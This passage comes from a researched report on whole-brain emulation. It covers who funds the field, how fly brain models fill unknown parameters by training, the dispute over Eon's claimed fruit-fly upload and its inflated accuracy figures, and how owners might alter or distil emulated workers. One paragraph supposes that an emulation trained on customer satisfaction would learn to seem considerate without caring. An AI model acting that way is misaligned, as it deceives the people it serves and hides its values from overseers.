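At least one of Eon's investors also has mixed reasons. When Untapped Ventures announced that it had joined the seed round, it listed three possible benefits beyond the financial return: treatments for neurological disease, a better understanding of consciousness, and faster AI development through "biological blueprints for intelligence". Eon could produce the first and third without a faithful emulation, because treatments may need only a model of the affected circuits and the third describes neuromorphic AI.

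Untapped may also have underestimated the work ahead. Its announcement treats the whole mouse brain, with some 75 million neurons, as already mapped. Schons estimates that a complete mouse connectome would still take about five years and $100 million, and that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion, of which the seed round would cover 0.35%.

### Science and medicine

Neuroscientists can silence one type of neuron in a model, run it, restore it to exactly the same state and try again with another type, which they can't do in an animal. They need the model to be accurate only where that affects the answer to their question. Schons gives the example of a model of 50,000 neurons from a column in the mouse's visual cortex. This is less than 0.1% of the mouse's brain, but someone who wants to know how the column responds to an image may not need the rest.

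Some scientists use AI to predict neural activity instead of building a model from measured parts. For example, they record from an animal's neurons while it watches videos and train a network to predict the responses. They can then try many new images on this "digital twin" and choose a few to show a living animal. The network doesn't need the same internal workings as the brain, so in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms it may be a simulation rather than an emulation.

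DARPA and IARPA, the American research agencies for defence and intelligence, have paid for some of the data these models need. Consortia they funded produced the largest dataset that combines neurons' activity with their wiring, according to a Simons Foundation profile of the neuroscientist Andreas Tolias, a pioneer of digital twins. Tolias himself aims to develop new forms of computing and more precise treatments for brain disorders, according to the profile.

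Drug testing is a more demanding use. Zanichelli and colleagues report that clinicians see emulations as a possible way to test neurological and psychiatric treatments faster and more cheaply than in living subjects. Schons hopes that researchers could run some mental health experiments on a computer first. Many psychiatric drugs act on receptors or on the brain's chemical signalling, which most current maps and models leave out. Antidepressants also usually take weeks to work, so a model without slow plasticity could not show their full effect.

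A company developing antidepressants might therefore have a commercial reason to pay for research on the learning rules that Flourish can ignore. It might need only a model of the affected circuits in a typical patient, without anyone's memories or ability to hold a conversation. The company could then pay for some of the most expensive research needed for a faithful emulation of a person and have no reason to finish one.

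Other medical companies don't model neurons at all. *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M* (Dina, 2026) describes a startup called Hemispheric, whose six-billion-parameter AI model, Descartes, interprets brain measurements taken without surgery. The article compares this to a blood test, which can reveal a disease without reproducing the body's workings. An AI could likewise learn which signals accompany a brain disorder without modelling the cells that produce them.

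The tools for mapping brains serve several of these customers at once. E11 Bio's job advertisement *Machine Learning Scientist* (2026) says the non-profit's technology should make connectomes 100 times cheaper, and lists neuroscience, treatments for brain disorders and "neuro-inspired computing" as beneficiaries. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. Bock wants to make the technique available across biology. A donor who funds better microscopes to study disease therefore also makes them cheaper for a company like Flourish.

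### How the money compares with the field

These sums differ by a factor of almost 300. They represent different kinds of funding, so the table is only a guide to scale.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Does it need a faithful emulation? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | $1 billion | AI that needs less data and computing | No | Stanciuc |
| Flourish | $500 million | Efficient AI that keeps learning | No | SiliconANGLE |
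| Hemispheric | $52 million | Interpreting brain measurements | No | Dina |
| The Biological Computing Co. | $25 million | Improving AI with living neurons | No | The Biological Computing Co. |
| Bock's project | $19 million | Wider access to connectome technology | No | The Transmitter |
| Eon Systems (seed round) | $3.5 million | Emulating whole brains | Yes, for its long-term goal | Untapped Ventures |

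The emulation field is small enough for a single investment of Flourish's size to matter. Zanichelli and colleagues counted fewer than 500 people working directly towards emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 when they included overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. Flourish's $500 million comes to more than $1 million for each person in the narrower group, and probably at least $100,000 for each in the wider one. If Flourish hired 50 people from the narrower group, it would employ more than a tenth of that group.

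Costs have also fallen enough that a single company could pay for a large brain map. In 2023, as Schons recounts, a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, that human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. Schons's newer estimate is $100 million per complete mouse connectome. Flourish's funding could pay for five at that price, so money would no longer be the main obstacle, though the company has not announced plans to make one.

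Zanichelli and colleagues recommend specialised startups and focused research organisations (non-profit teams set up to solve one technical problem) because they think the remaining work is too large and too much like engineering for ordinary academic laboratories. They also recommend producing validated emulations of small animals first, partly to justify investment in emulating mammals. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the report, works at Eon. The advice makes technical sense, but a startup has to show its investors progress every few years. Without patient funders, it will be under pressure to earn money from whatever it has built by then.

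### Using the data before an emulation exists

In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that developers would use brain data for AI long before anyone could upload a person. A first complete human scan would come after decades of work on insects, mice and monkeys, and on pieces of many human brains. Branwen found it hard to believe that people would spend so much on this data for so long and not use it until the first upload was ready.

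Branwen proposed a specific use, called "brain imitation learning". Artificial networks that recognise images already develop patterns of activity somewhat like those in the visual parts of the brain. Recordings from the brain might therefore contain information that would help a network learn. A developer could add a second goal to its usual training:

total error = error on the task + λ × mismatch with the brain recordings

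λ sets how much the recordings influence training. At zero, training is ordinary. At higher values, the network's solution must also resemble the brain's. The recordings only guide training, so they can come from many people and cover just part of each brain. Branwen compared this to training a language model on a large body of text before adapting it to particular tasks. The resulting network would not be a copy of any one person, so a developer would lack whatever assurance might come from uploading someone of known character.

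Branwen's *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* describes how such a project could produce something usable at each stage. It proposes modeling each brain region separately with a type of neural network that Branwen calls an AUNN. The models would be "useful on their own" and could also work together as a rough model of the whole brain. Researchers would replace them with more realistic simulations as data arrived, and scan more regions until the budget ran out. A developer following this plan would have models to use, and possibly sell, well before achieving an upload.

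The history of Flourish supports part of Branwen's argument, because the people behind the company began looking for commercial uses before anyone had mapped a whole mouse brain, let alone a human one. Before co-founding Catalio Capital, Jacob Vogelstein conceived and led MICrONS, a US intelligence community programme that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Catalio says that the idea for Flourish came from that programme, and that Vogelstein's brother Joshua co-founded both Flourish and the Open Connectome Project.

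AI was part of the reason for collecting this data. In Citybiz's article, another Catalio co-founder describes MICrONS as a research programme in "NeuroAI", the field that combines neuroscience with AI. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* likewise expects the map to inform AI models. Branwen asks what people would do with the data for all those years, and some of the answers are less worrying, such as basic science and medical research. But if scientists publish their data, AI developers can use it too, whatever the original funder intended.

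Companies that make brain implants may become another source of recordings. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) lists $4.32 billion in financing for 31 companies working on implants and related devices, more than eight times what Flourish raised. These companies' customers want to restore movement, sight or speech, or to treat disease, and none of this requires an emulation. But patients' recordings are private medical data, so a company could not simply give them to an AI developer.

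In reply to Branwen, another commenter doubted that better images of the brain would help AI much without better models of individual neurons. The commenter argued that evolution shaped the brain's wiring to suit the behaviour of biological neurons. Artificial neurons behave differently, so the same wiring might work no better for them than a design engineers had found by other means. The commenter was not very confident of this, and acknowledged that training a network to imitate the brain's activity could get round the problem.

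The two arguments are strongest for different kinds of data. Imitation learning as Branwen describes it works best with recordings of activity, which researchers must make while the brain is alive. The reply applies most directly to wiring maps, which Flourish will produce with electron microscopes. The company could address it by combining its images with recordings from living neurons, as Tolias's consortia did. Otherwise it would have to infer what neurons do from their structure alone, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

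## What happens when the missing parts are filled in by training?

A developer with a wiring map and few recordings can build a model before anyone knows what each neuron does. The developer leaves the neurons' unknown properties open and lets a computer adjust them until the model performs some task well. This method, called gap-filling, costs much less than measuring the properties, and it has produced good science in fruit flies. But a model that owes its performance to training may perform like a brain without working like one, and a dispute in March 2026 over a simulated fly was largely about this difference.

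### How gap-filling works

The part of the fruit fly's visual system that detects motion provides a clear example. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, knew from electron microscopy which of its neurons connect and through how many synapses. They also had evidence of whether each connection excites or inhibits. They did not know how strongly a single synapse acts or how quickly each neuron responds. So they fixed what they knew and left the rest free. In their model, the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

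w = s × n × α

Here n is the number of synapses in the wiring map, s is +1 for an excitatory connection and −1 for an inhibitory one, and α is the unknown strength of one synapse. All connections between the same two types of neuron share one α. Among these connections, one with ten synapses is therefore twice as strong as one with five, whatever the value of α. Each type of neuron has two more unknowns, its response time and its resting voltage. The model has 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections but only 734 free parameters. Without the wiring map, it would have had more than a million.

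Training then set the 734 numbers. The group fed video clips to the model's light-sensing cells, and a small extra network used the activity of the simulated neurons to estimate how each part of the image was moving. An algorithm compared the estimate with the true motion, calculated how a small change in each free number would affect the error, and adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce it, repeating this many times. The extra network received activity from only one instant at a time, so the simulated neurons had to detect the motion.

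The group used no recordings of neural activity in training, yet the model's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Biologists know whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or to darkening, and the typical prediction was right for all of them. Accurate predictions required both the wiring and the training. Models with the real wiring but random values for the free numbers poorly predicted which direction of motion a cell prefers. Trained models that had only the average wiring between cell types also predicted activity poorly.

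However, the 50 models the group trained did not all reach the same solution. In a real fly, a cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. In one cluster of models it did the same, in a second it responded to downward motion, and in a third it had no preference. Their average errors on the motion-detection task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so models with a reversed T4c did only 0.4% worse than models that had it right. Across all 50 models, lower error did go with more realistic cells (a correlation of 0.60), so the score was some guide to fidelity. But a developer who trained one model and looked only at its score could have had a reversed cell and no reason to suspect it.

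How far training can be trusted depends on how much is left to fill in. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, where they could check the result against the right answer. They built a network, pretended to know only its connections, and trained a second network with the same connections on the same task. When the original had a tenth of all possible connections, the activity of matching neurons correlated at 0.85. When it had 80% of them, the correlation fell to 0.38. Adding even noisy estimates of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9. Real brains are sparsely wired, which is encouraging. But the connection strengths in these networks were fixed once training ended, while a brain's keep changing, and a wiring map provides much less information about the rules for those changes.

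Researchers can also leave out the wiring. *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* (Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) models how a male fly chases a female and sings to her. Ordinary artificial networks, not meant to be biologically realistic, handle the vision and the decisions. A narrow layer between them has one unit for each of 23 types of visual neuron. To tie the units to the neurons, the researchers silenced each type in living males, recorded their courtship, and switched off the matching unit when training the model on those recordings.

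The model predicted the males' movements and song reliably, but its units matched their neurons less closely. When the group recorded five of the types in live flies, the matching units accounted for about 35% of the variation in response, after correction for noise. The same network did worse without the matched silencing, so experiments that interfere with the brain can make a trained model more like it. Using real recordings to align the units with the neurons raised the figure to about 65%.

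Training the missing parts appeals to developers because a computer can score performance automatically, thousands of times an hour, and every score helps to improve the model. Fidelity is much slower to check. Cowley and colleagues had to hold flies still under a microscope to see whether five units resembled five types of neuron, and nobody can record every neuron in a living person. A project short of money or time will therefore tend to measure only what it must and train the rest, as the $10 million "Lo-Fi" mouse proposal would have done.

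### Eon's fly

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, posted a video of a simulated fly. On the left, the fly walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. On the right, a fly brain made of coloured dots flickers above the words "simultaneous brain emulation". The Verge reported in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* that Wissner-Gross called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation".

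On 8 March, the chief executive went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), crediting the fly with "91% behavior accuracy" and calling it "a real uploaded animal". In the same thread, Andregg acknowledged that nobody had scanned the fly's body, so Eon could not trace the motor neurons to the muscles, and that the brain model had no plasticity, so the fly could not form long-term memories.

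A technical account followed two days later. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly as an integration of models that other groups had already published. The brain is the 2024 Berkeley model of feeding and grooming, whose lead author was Philip Shiu. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints, which came with software controllers for walking. The two run in a loop:

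1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a handful of output neurons and converts their activity into simple commands, such as turn, walk forward, groom or feed.
4. The controllers move the body for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

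Two types of neuron steer the simulated fly and a third sets its forward speed. All three are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body, and a real fly has over 1,000 of them. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique published later that month, a real fly also has about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, that turn these signals into coordinated steps. Eon models none of the nerve cord. The company compares its approach to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

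Eon Systems acknowledges in this account that the fly has few senses and behaviours, and that hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. Staff chose by hand how strongly each output neuron should affect the body, and the company calls some of these choices arbitrary. It describes the model's visual activity as "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. The company also says the result does not prove that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

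Eon's fly therefore combines trained and untrained parts. The central brain model was not trained, but the walking controllers were trained to imitate real flies, and the visual system is the trained motion model of Lappalainen and colleagues. People connected the brain model to the body by hand. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* instead reports that Eon joined the pieces using deep reinforcement learning, which trains an artificial network by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. Eon's own description is more specific and probably more accurate, but the company has not released enough detail for outsiders to check it.

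### What the critics said

Most of the objections concerned the body. Because the controllers can already produce a fly's gait, almost any signal that triggers the right controller at the right time will produce movement that looks like fly behaviour. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would make much the same video. NeuroMechFly's developers had published a similar-looking demonstration that used no connectome.

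Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in stabilisers can turn a badly timed signal into a normal step, so viewers may be watching the body correct the brain's mistakes. The virtual world may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at any moment. The foundation points out that the flickering activity on the right of the video comes from the visual model, while a separate model steers the fly on the left. Eon itself calls that activity, the most brain-like part of the video, decorative.

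However, the real wiring seems to help select the fly's behaviour, even though it doesn't produce the leg movements. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) took almost all of the model's settings from earlier research and left a single number free, the effect of one synapse. When they stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons at a moderate rate, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's mouthparts fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one run out of 100. Eon's fly uses the same motor neuron to trigger feeding, so with shuffled connections it would probably not eat when it reached the banana. Eon has not published the same test for the fly with a body, and Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the visual model, told The Transmitter that it was unclear whether Eon's fly was any more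 accurate than a random network.

The rest of the dispute was about the word "upload". Andregg told The Verge that uploading has levels. By that definition, according to the critique, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it, and so is any model that uses anatomical wiring. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) was more generous, calling the results very preliminary but encouraging, and worth celebrating.

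Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, largely agreed with the critics about the wording. Shiu told The Transmitter that the simulation was "not a full blown copy" of a fly and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model" instead. Shiu added that the company had partly intended to present the work as exciting and no longer science fiction.

That intention is a commercial reason to show a partial emulation early. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* estimates that a few hundred neuroscientists would have read the technical post on its own, whereas the claim of an upload reached millions. Startups need investors, who notice headlines, so a partial model can be valuable to its owner as publicity before it can do any paid work, and more valuable if people think it is faithful. Carboncopies Foundation, which itself promotes emulation, fears that such claims will make the whole field lose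 credibility when the results disappoint.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Andregg reported an accuracy of 91% for Eon's fly. Wissner-Gross's announcement, *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gave 95%, but attributed that figure to the 2024 brain model and noted that the model had no body. Both figures trace back to the work of Shiu and colleagues, who tested 164 of the model's predictions on living flies and found 91% of them correct.

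One experiment tested 106 of those predictions. The group used light to activate one type of neuron at a time and watched whether the fly lifted its mouthparts. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and ten of them produced it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of those produced it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, which is probably where the higher figure comes from.

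| Score | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 95% | The experiment on 106 types of neuron |
| 91% | All 164 predictions |
| 84% | The 58 predictions outside that experiment |
| 87% | What a rule that always predicted "no movement" would score on the 106 types |

The last row shows why the headline numbers make the model look better than it is. Only 14 of the 106 types made the fly move, so someone who knew nothing about its wiring could have scored 87% by answering "no" every time. The model's achievement was identifying ten of the 14 with only one false alarm. That result and the 84% on the more varied tests are both impressive for a model with one free number.

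These figures all describe how a brain without a body responds when someone stimulates or silences particular neurons, mostly in a circuit for feeding. They do not measure how the fly in the video walks, steers or finds food. Andregg's phrase "behavior accuracy" suggests that someone compared the simulated fly's behaviour with a real fly's, but Eon's technical account reports no such comparison. Andregg also credited the 91% only to the connections, their strengths, their signs and a simple model of the neuron. The body's trained controllers are missing from that list because they had no part in the tests, although they produced most of what viewers saw.

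### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group at the University of Washington posted a deliberately absurd reply. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the brain of a worm to the body of a fly and trained the combination to walk. (Eon had approached two members of the group about a collaboration the year before, but nothing came of it.)

The brain was a simulation of the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, with connection strengths set by the number of synapses. The body was a simulated fly with 42 actuators in its six legs and 148 sensors measuring the position and movement of its joints. The group mixed the sensor signals at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, ignoring what each neuron does in a worm. An artificial network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. Deep reinforcement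 learning adjusted only this network, until the legs reproduced the recorded movements of real flies.

The result walked much like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The simulated worm neurons were active in a regular rhythm because the stepping legs drove the sensors, which drove the neurons, though a viewer might have taken the rhythm for a sign of life. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce behavior faithfully without being biologically faithful, and they call their own model scientifically meaningless.

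They also argue that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's brain, since all the learning happened in the trained interface. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A reviewer for eLife, which published the study with its reviews in August, asked for controls that replaced the worm's wiring with a random network, a shuffled version or some other simple system. Without those controls, nobody can tell how much the worm's wiring contributed.

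The worm circuit may have contributed something. Two reviewers pointed out that worms move by bending rhythmically, and a circuit that can generate a rhythm might be a reasonable starting point for walking. One of them suspected that the method would be harder to apply to behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. The same reviewer asked how the group would have known that their model was useless if they had not built it to be. The video might have looked the same if they had used a fly's brain and connected the sensors properly. Another reviewer noted that the criticism applies equally to academic models that fill gaps by reinforcement learning, and that imitating a short stretch of walking may be an easy task. The journal's editors judged the evidence for the basic claim "solid" but wanted more analysis, and the August version includes no revisions.

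Despite these objections, the study shows that the wrong brain can produce convincing behaviour, since one case is enough to establish this. But the objections do limit how far the result applies to Eon's fly. The sphinx walked because training fitted its interface to its target. Eon says it set its interface by hand, which makes it much less likely that a wrong brain would produce the right behaviour at the right moment. The two projects are most comparable in the legs, where both relied on training.

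The reason training matters so much is a matter of probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a brain model is faithful, and that a faithful model would certainly pass a test of behaviour. If an unfaithful model would pass only 1% of the time, a pass raises the chance of fidelity to 96%:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.96

If the developer trains every model on the same behaviour until 90% of the unfaithful ones also pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is faithful from 20% to only 22%. These numbers are invented, apart from the 1%, which is based on the shuffled fly brains that activated the feeding neuron once in 100 runs. A good performance can therefore be strong evidence that an untrained model is faithful, but it is almost no evidence if the model was trained to produce it.

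Evidence that played no part in the training avoids this problem. The visual model was trained on motion and then predicted the activity of individual neurons, which was not in its training data. For the same reason, the Carboncopies Foundation wants anyone who claims to have an emulation to show that its internal activity matches a living animal's. A developer who wants to sell the model has less reason to make this comparison.

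### Does training add ability faster than humanity?

The 2026 post that considers emulation research harmful by default applies the same worry to people. It argues that each time a project trains a missing part instead of measuring it, the project mixes something non-human into what it copied from a human brain, which weakens the reason for expecting the result to have human values. It is much easier to find a mechanism that works than the one people have, because there is a clear training signal for usefulness but not for being human. In the post's hypothetical example, an emulation starts out like a person and slowly becomes alien because its trained learning rules are as effective as human ones but not the same. Further training would make it more capable but would do little to make it more human.

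The fly studies show that training can improve performance without recovering the brain's own method. A worm's brain drove a fly's legs, and models with a reversed T4c cell detected motion almost as well as correct ones. The studies give less support to the claim that ability grows faster than fidelity. Among the 50 visual models, those that performed better also tended to have more realistic cells, so ability and fidelity rose together to some extent.

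That result came from favourable conditions, though. The group had detailed wiring and few free parameters, and it chose a task that the fly's circuit performs in life. A company filling in the learning rules of a human emulation would have far less to constrain them, and would probably choose tasks for their commercial value. There is no particular reason to expect that training an emulation to write software would give it the donor's learning rules. Training it to imitate the donor's behaviour would be closer to the aim, but wouldn't guarantee the right rules either, since the sphinx also imitated real flies.

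A model of a fly is not direct evidence about human values. A computer can calculate the correct answer for motion, and biologists know which cells detect it, but nobody has an equivalent score for compassion or a list of the cells responsible. The analogy could fail in either direction. If decency depends on many overlapping mechanisms, as the mild effects of antidepressants on people's concern for others might suggest, one badly trained part may do little harm. If it depends on the small, specialised groups of neurons that Byrnes describes, training on paid work might never reproduce them. An emulation trained on customer satisfaction would still learn to sound considerate whether or not it cared about the customer, and its owner could not tell from the satisfaction scores whether it did.

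## Why would an owner alter an emulation that already works?

Tallinn asked what would happen if giving up part of an emulation's humanity brought some other advantage. For example, a company that owns a faithful emulation already capable of a useful job could earn more if the emulation worked faster, concentrated for longer, obeyed more readily or ran on fewer chips. Some ways of achieving this would leave the copied brain unchanged, but others would produce something that the original person's friends might not recognise.

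### Getting more from an unaltered brain

The simplest method is to choose carefully whom to copy. An employer who needs a thousand contract lawyers can scan one excellent lawyer and run a thousand copies. The employer can also train one copy before duplicating it, which spreads the training cost over all of them. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, and predicts that the typical worker would be about as exceptional as a billionaire or an Olympic gold medallist is today.

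Employers would select for character as well as skill. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson predicted that investors who lent money to pay for copies would look for capable people with the most "extreme and pliable values", because such people would be the most likely to repay. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. An owner could therefore have an unusually obedient workforce even if every emulation were a faithful copy of someone's brain.

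Selecting more productive people to copy brings smaller further gains as the pool of candidates grows. Suppose that people's output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, an invented figure. The best of 1,000 people would then produce about 65% more than average, and the best of 10,000 about 77% more. Once every employer is copying people from the top of the same list, an employer that wants to do better has to change how it uses the copies or change the copies themselves.

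One way to use emulations differently is to save an emulation's complete state and load it again later. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk presenting joint work with Shulman, Salamon suggests saving a copy of yourself at peak productivity and rebooting from it if you start to feel differently. Salamon adds that "Big Brother" could use the same trick to keep someone's goals in a particular arrangement. Hanson expects short-lived copies called spurs to do most of the work. They would start in the morning and end or retire the same day, often doing tasks that take about an hour of their own time. Using spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the employer would lose whatever the spurs might have learned from the task.

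Restoring a saved copy helps safety by erasing any drift in the worker's values along with its memories. But it also gives the owner a reason to start altering the emulation. A worker that exists for only a few minutes has little use for the slow rules of plasticity, and a model without them should run on about half as many chips.

Owners might get loyalty without editing the emulations. In Hanson's account, emulations agree to occasional simulations that they cannot tell from reality at the time. A worker who finds an unusual chance to steal from its employer may therefore suspect a test and behave well.

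### Changing the brain itself

Engineers could do things to an emulation that surgeons cannot do to a patient, and *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, gives several examples. Engineers could make any neuron fire at any time, or set how many receptors each cell has for a chemical signal, including in patterns that never occur in a living brain. Changing the receptors might change what the emulation finds pleasant or painful. Engineers could also change a single region and undo the change afterwards, whereas a drug spreads through the whole brain and body.

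An owner could look for useful changes without understanding the brain. They could save the emulation, make one change, give it some work and score the result, then reload the saved state and try something else. Hanson wrote in 1994 that someone would probably combine reruns from identical starting points with crude methods, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, if this proved effective, though the essay does not advocate it. Testing changes this way could also detect smaller effects than an ordinary drug trial, which has to compare different people, because the altered and unaltered workers would be the same person at the same moment.

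If one change in 10,000 is an improvement, 30,000 trials give a 95% chance of finding at least one:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* predicts that experiments like these would be very cheap and describes scenarios with tens of thousands or even billions of them. That seems too optimistic for the first emulations. Running one is estimated to cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, so 30,000 one-hour trials would cost $600 million to $2.4 billion. An owner could save money by experimenting on a small region of the brain or by keeping the trials short. But a trial of a few minutes might show that a change sharpens attention without showing how it affects the emulation's mood a month later.

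An owner could also remove functions that the job doesn't require. An emulated lawyer with no body has little use for the circuits that control walking, and deleting a tenth of the emulation's synapses would save roughly a tenth of the memory. The thread also suggests that an employer would prefer a worker that is not a person and to which it owes no ethical obligations. If a government gave rights to emulations that counted as persons, an owner could try to escape the law by removing whatever made them count.

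The largest saving might come from distillation, training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. AI companies already make small language models from large ones this way. The owner would run the emulation in many situations, record what it did and train the small network to respond similarly. If the brain divides neatly into regions, the owner could instead train a separate network to reproduce each region's activity. Recordings of that activity would provide much more information per hour than the emulation's words and actions.

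Nobody knows how far distillation could compress a brain. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. A detailed simulation would need 300 to 1,000 times more, even if it updated only active synapses. If the hourly cost fell by the same factor, it would be between $20 and $270, which is within the range that companies pay skilled staff. A drug-like change that doubled a worker's output would only halve the cost of its work. If distillation works, it could therefore be the most profitable alteration.

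It would also be one of the hardest to check. The next few seconds of someone's behaviour may be fairly easy to imitate, but how their beliefs change over several years is harder. To show the small network a year of experience, the owner might have to run the full emulation for a year, which would cost $175 million to $700 million, or a fifth of that at five times normal speed. The emulated person would have to live through that year, which also raises moral objections. Recording only working hours would be cheaper, but the small network might then learn how the person drafts a contract but not how they treat a friend.

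### The Boss argument

The thread's main argument concerns the motives of whoever controls an emulation. It uses the name "the Boss" for an outsider who wants to make money from the emulation's work. The Boss wants more output, closer attention to the task and fast connections to other computers. The Boss would also like to create workers and switch them off at will, without interruptions from regulators or protesters. Altering the emulation would help with all of these. So if emulations are "sufficiently malleable", the thread concludes, employers will choose altered ones and there will be no economy of faithful emulations. (The thread calls a considerably altered emulation "neuromorphic", although it began as a copy of a particular person.)

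Copying makes this argument stronger, because an owner pays to find an improvement once and can then apply it to every copy. Suppose a million copies of one worker each earn $50,000 a year. A change that made them 1% more productive would be worth $500 million a year, enough to justify a large research programme, while the same gain in a single human worker would be worth only $500 a year.

The argument applies less well to people who want something other than labour. Someone who uploads a parent wants that parent, and a scientist who wants to predict how a living person will react needs an accurate copy of them. But according to the thread, even these owners probably wouldn't want complete fidelity, because anyone who cared about an upload would have little reason to make it go through vascular dementia at the end of its life.

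Employers would also have some reason to leave a good worker alone. A hospital that runs an unaltered copy of a successful surgeon can point to the surgeon's record. If it edits the copy, that record becomes weaker evidence, and the hospital may have to test the copy again before patients or insurers will trust it. This makes edits that offer small gains less attractive in jobs where mistakes are serious. The record matters much less in jobs where the employer can measure the results every day.

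The thread forecasts, "with considerable but not complete certainty", that experiments on emulations would quickly teach engineers how the brain's structure produces its functions. It leaves open whether that knowledge would lead to better designs, and includes a request for evidence on both sides.

### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson starts from much the same motives but concludes that emulated workers would remain recognisably human, because nobody would understand the brain well enough to reorganise it beyond "a limited set of tweaks". *The Age of Em* usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation, in which firms quickly abandon less productive practices. In this scenario, wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware. Emulations might work 12 hours of each day they experience, and after a few centuries of experience their minds become too inflexible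 to compete with younger ones.

Hanson describes an economy with 1,000 useful tweaks to emulations. He expects them to reduce inclinations, such as those for art, sex or parenting, but thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. Firms might enlarge or shrink particular regions of the brain. Features that support social interaction, embody shared standards or occur in most mammals would last longest.

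Hanson expects limits because the brain is a tangle. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange, compares it to decades-old financial software that survives only as object code, the instructions for the machine, without the more readable version that programmers wrote. Even with dozens of such programs, working out a general design for a financial system would be very hard. A reply in the same exchange warns that the comparison may mislead because emulations will not be much like today's software.

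Salamon also likens the brain to "spaghetti code", but draws a more worrying conclusion. Evolution improved brains by trying variations without understanding them, and the owners of emulations could do the same. They could vary an emulation's education as well as its biology, then copy any version that worked onto all their hardware. This is partly compatible with Hanson's position, because his analogy shows why a new design would be difficult, and trial and error doesn't require one. But evolution had millions of years and enormous populations, while an owner has to pay for each trial.

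Hanson also thinks the limits could end. *If Uploads Come First* says that the era of uploads would end if people learned enough about the brain's organisation to modify it substantially, merge copies or split off "partials" of minds. Hanson suspects that, until then, ordinary human values are varied and flexible enough for employers to find the workers they want without using drugs or torture. This is plausible for the first employers, but less reassuring once they have all hired copies of the same people and are looking for a further advantage.

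The blogger Scott Alexander thought employers would go much further. *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply to Alexander's review of the book, quotes his prediction that emulations would be "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". Doctors used both lobotomies and psychiatric drugs long before they understood how either affected the brain, so Hanson's limit on redesign does not rule this out. But lobotomies often left patients apathetic and without initiative, which few employers would want. Alexander's prediction therefore depends on owners finding treatments that remove distractions without reducing ability.

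### How far can a brain be changed?

Evidence about how easily brains can be changed comes from drugs, genes, sleep and injuries, and it is mixed. Some of it shows that a brain is easy to change, but an employer also needs the change to be an improvement, which is much harder to show.

Drugs provide the best evidence for the Boss argument. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and stimulants help some people concentrate, without anyone redesigning the brain. An owner could go further than a doctor, because an emulation has no liver or heart to damage and can be reloaded if something goes wrong. But decades of research have produced no drug that makes a healthy person dramatically more capable. This evidence suggests that owners could shift an emulation's mood or motivation quite easily, but not that they could make it much more intelligent.

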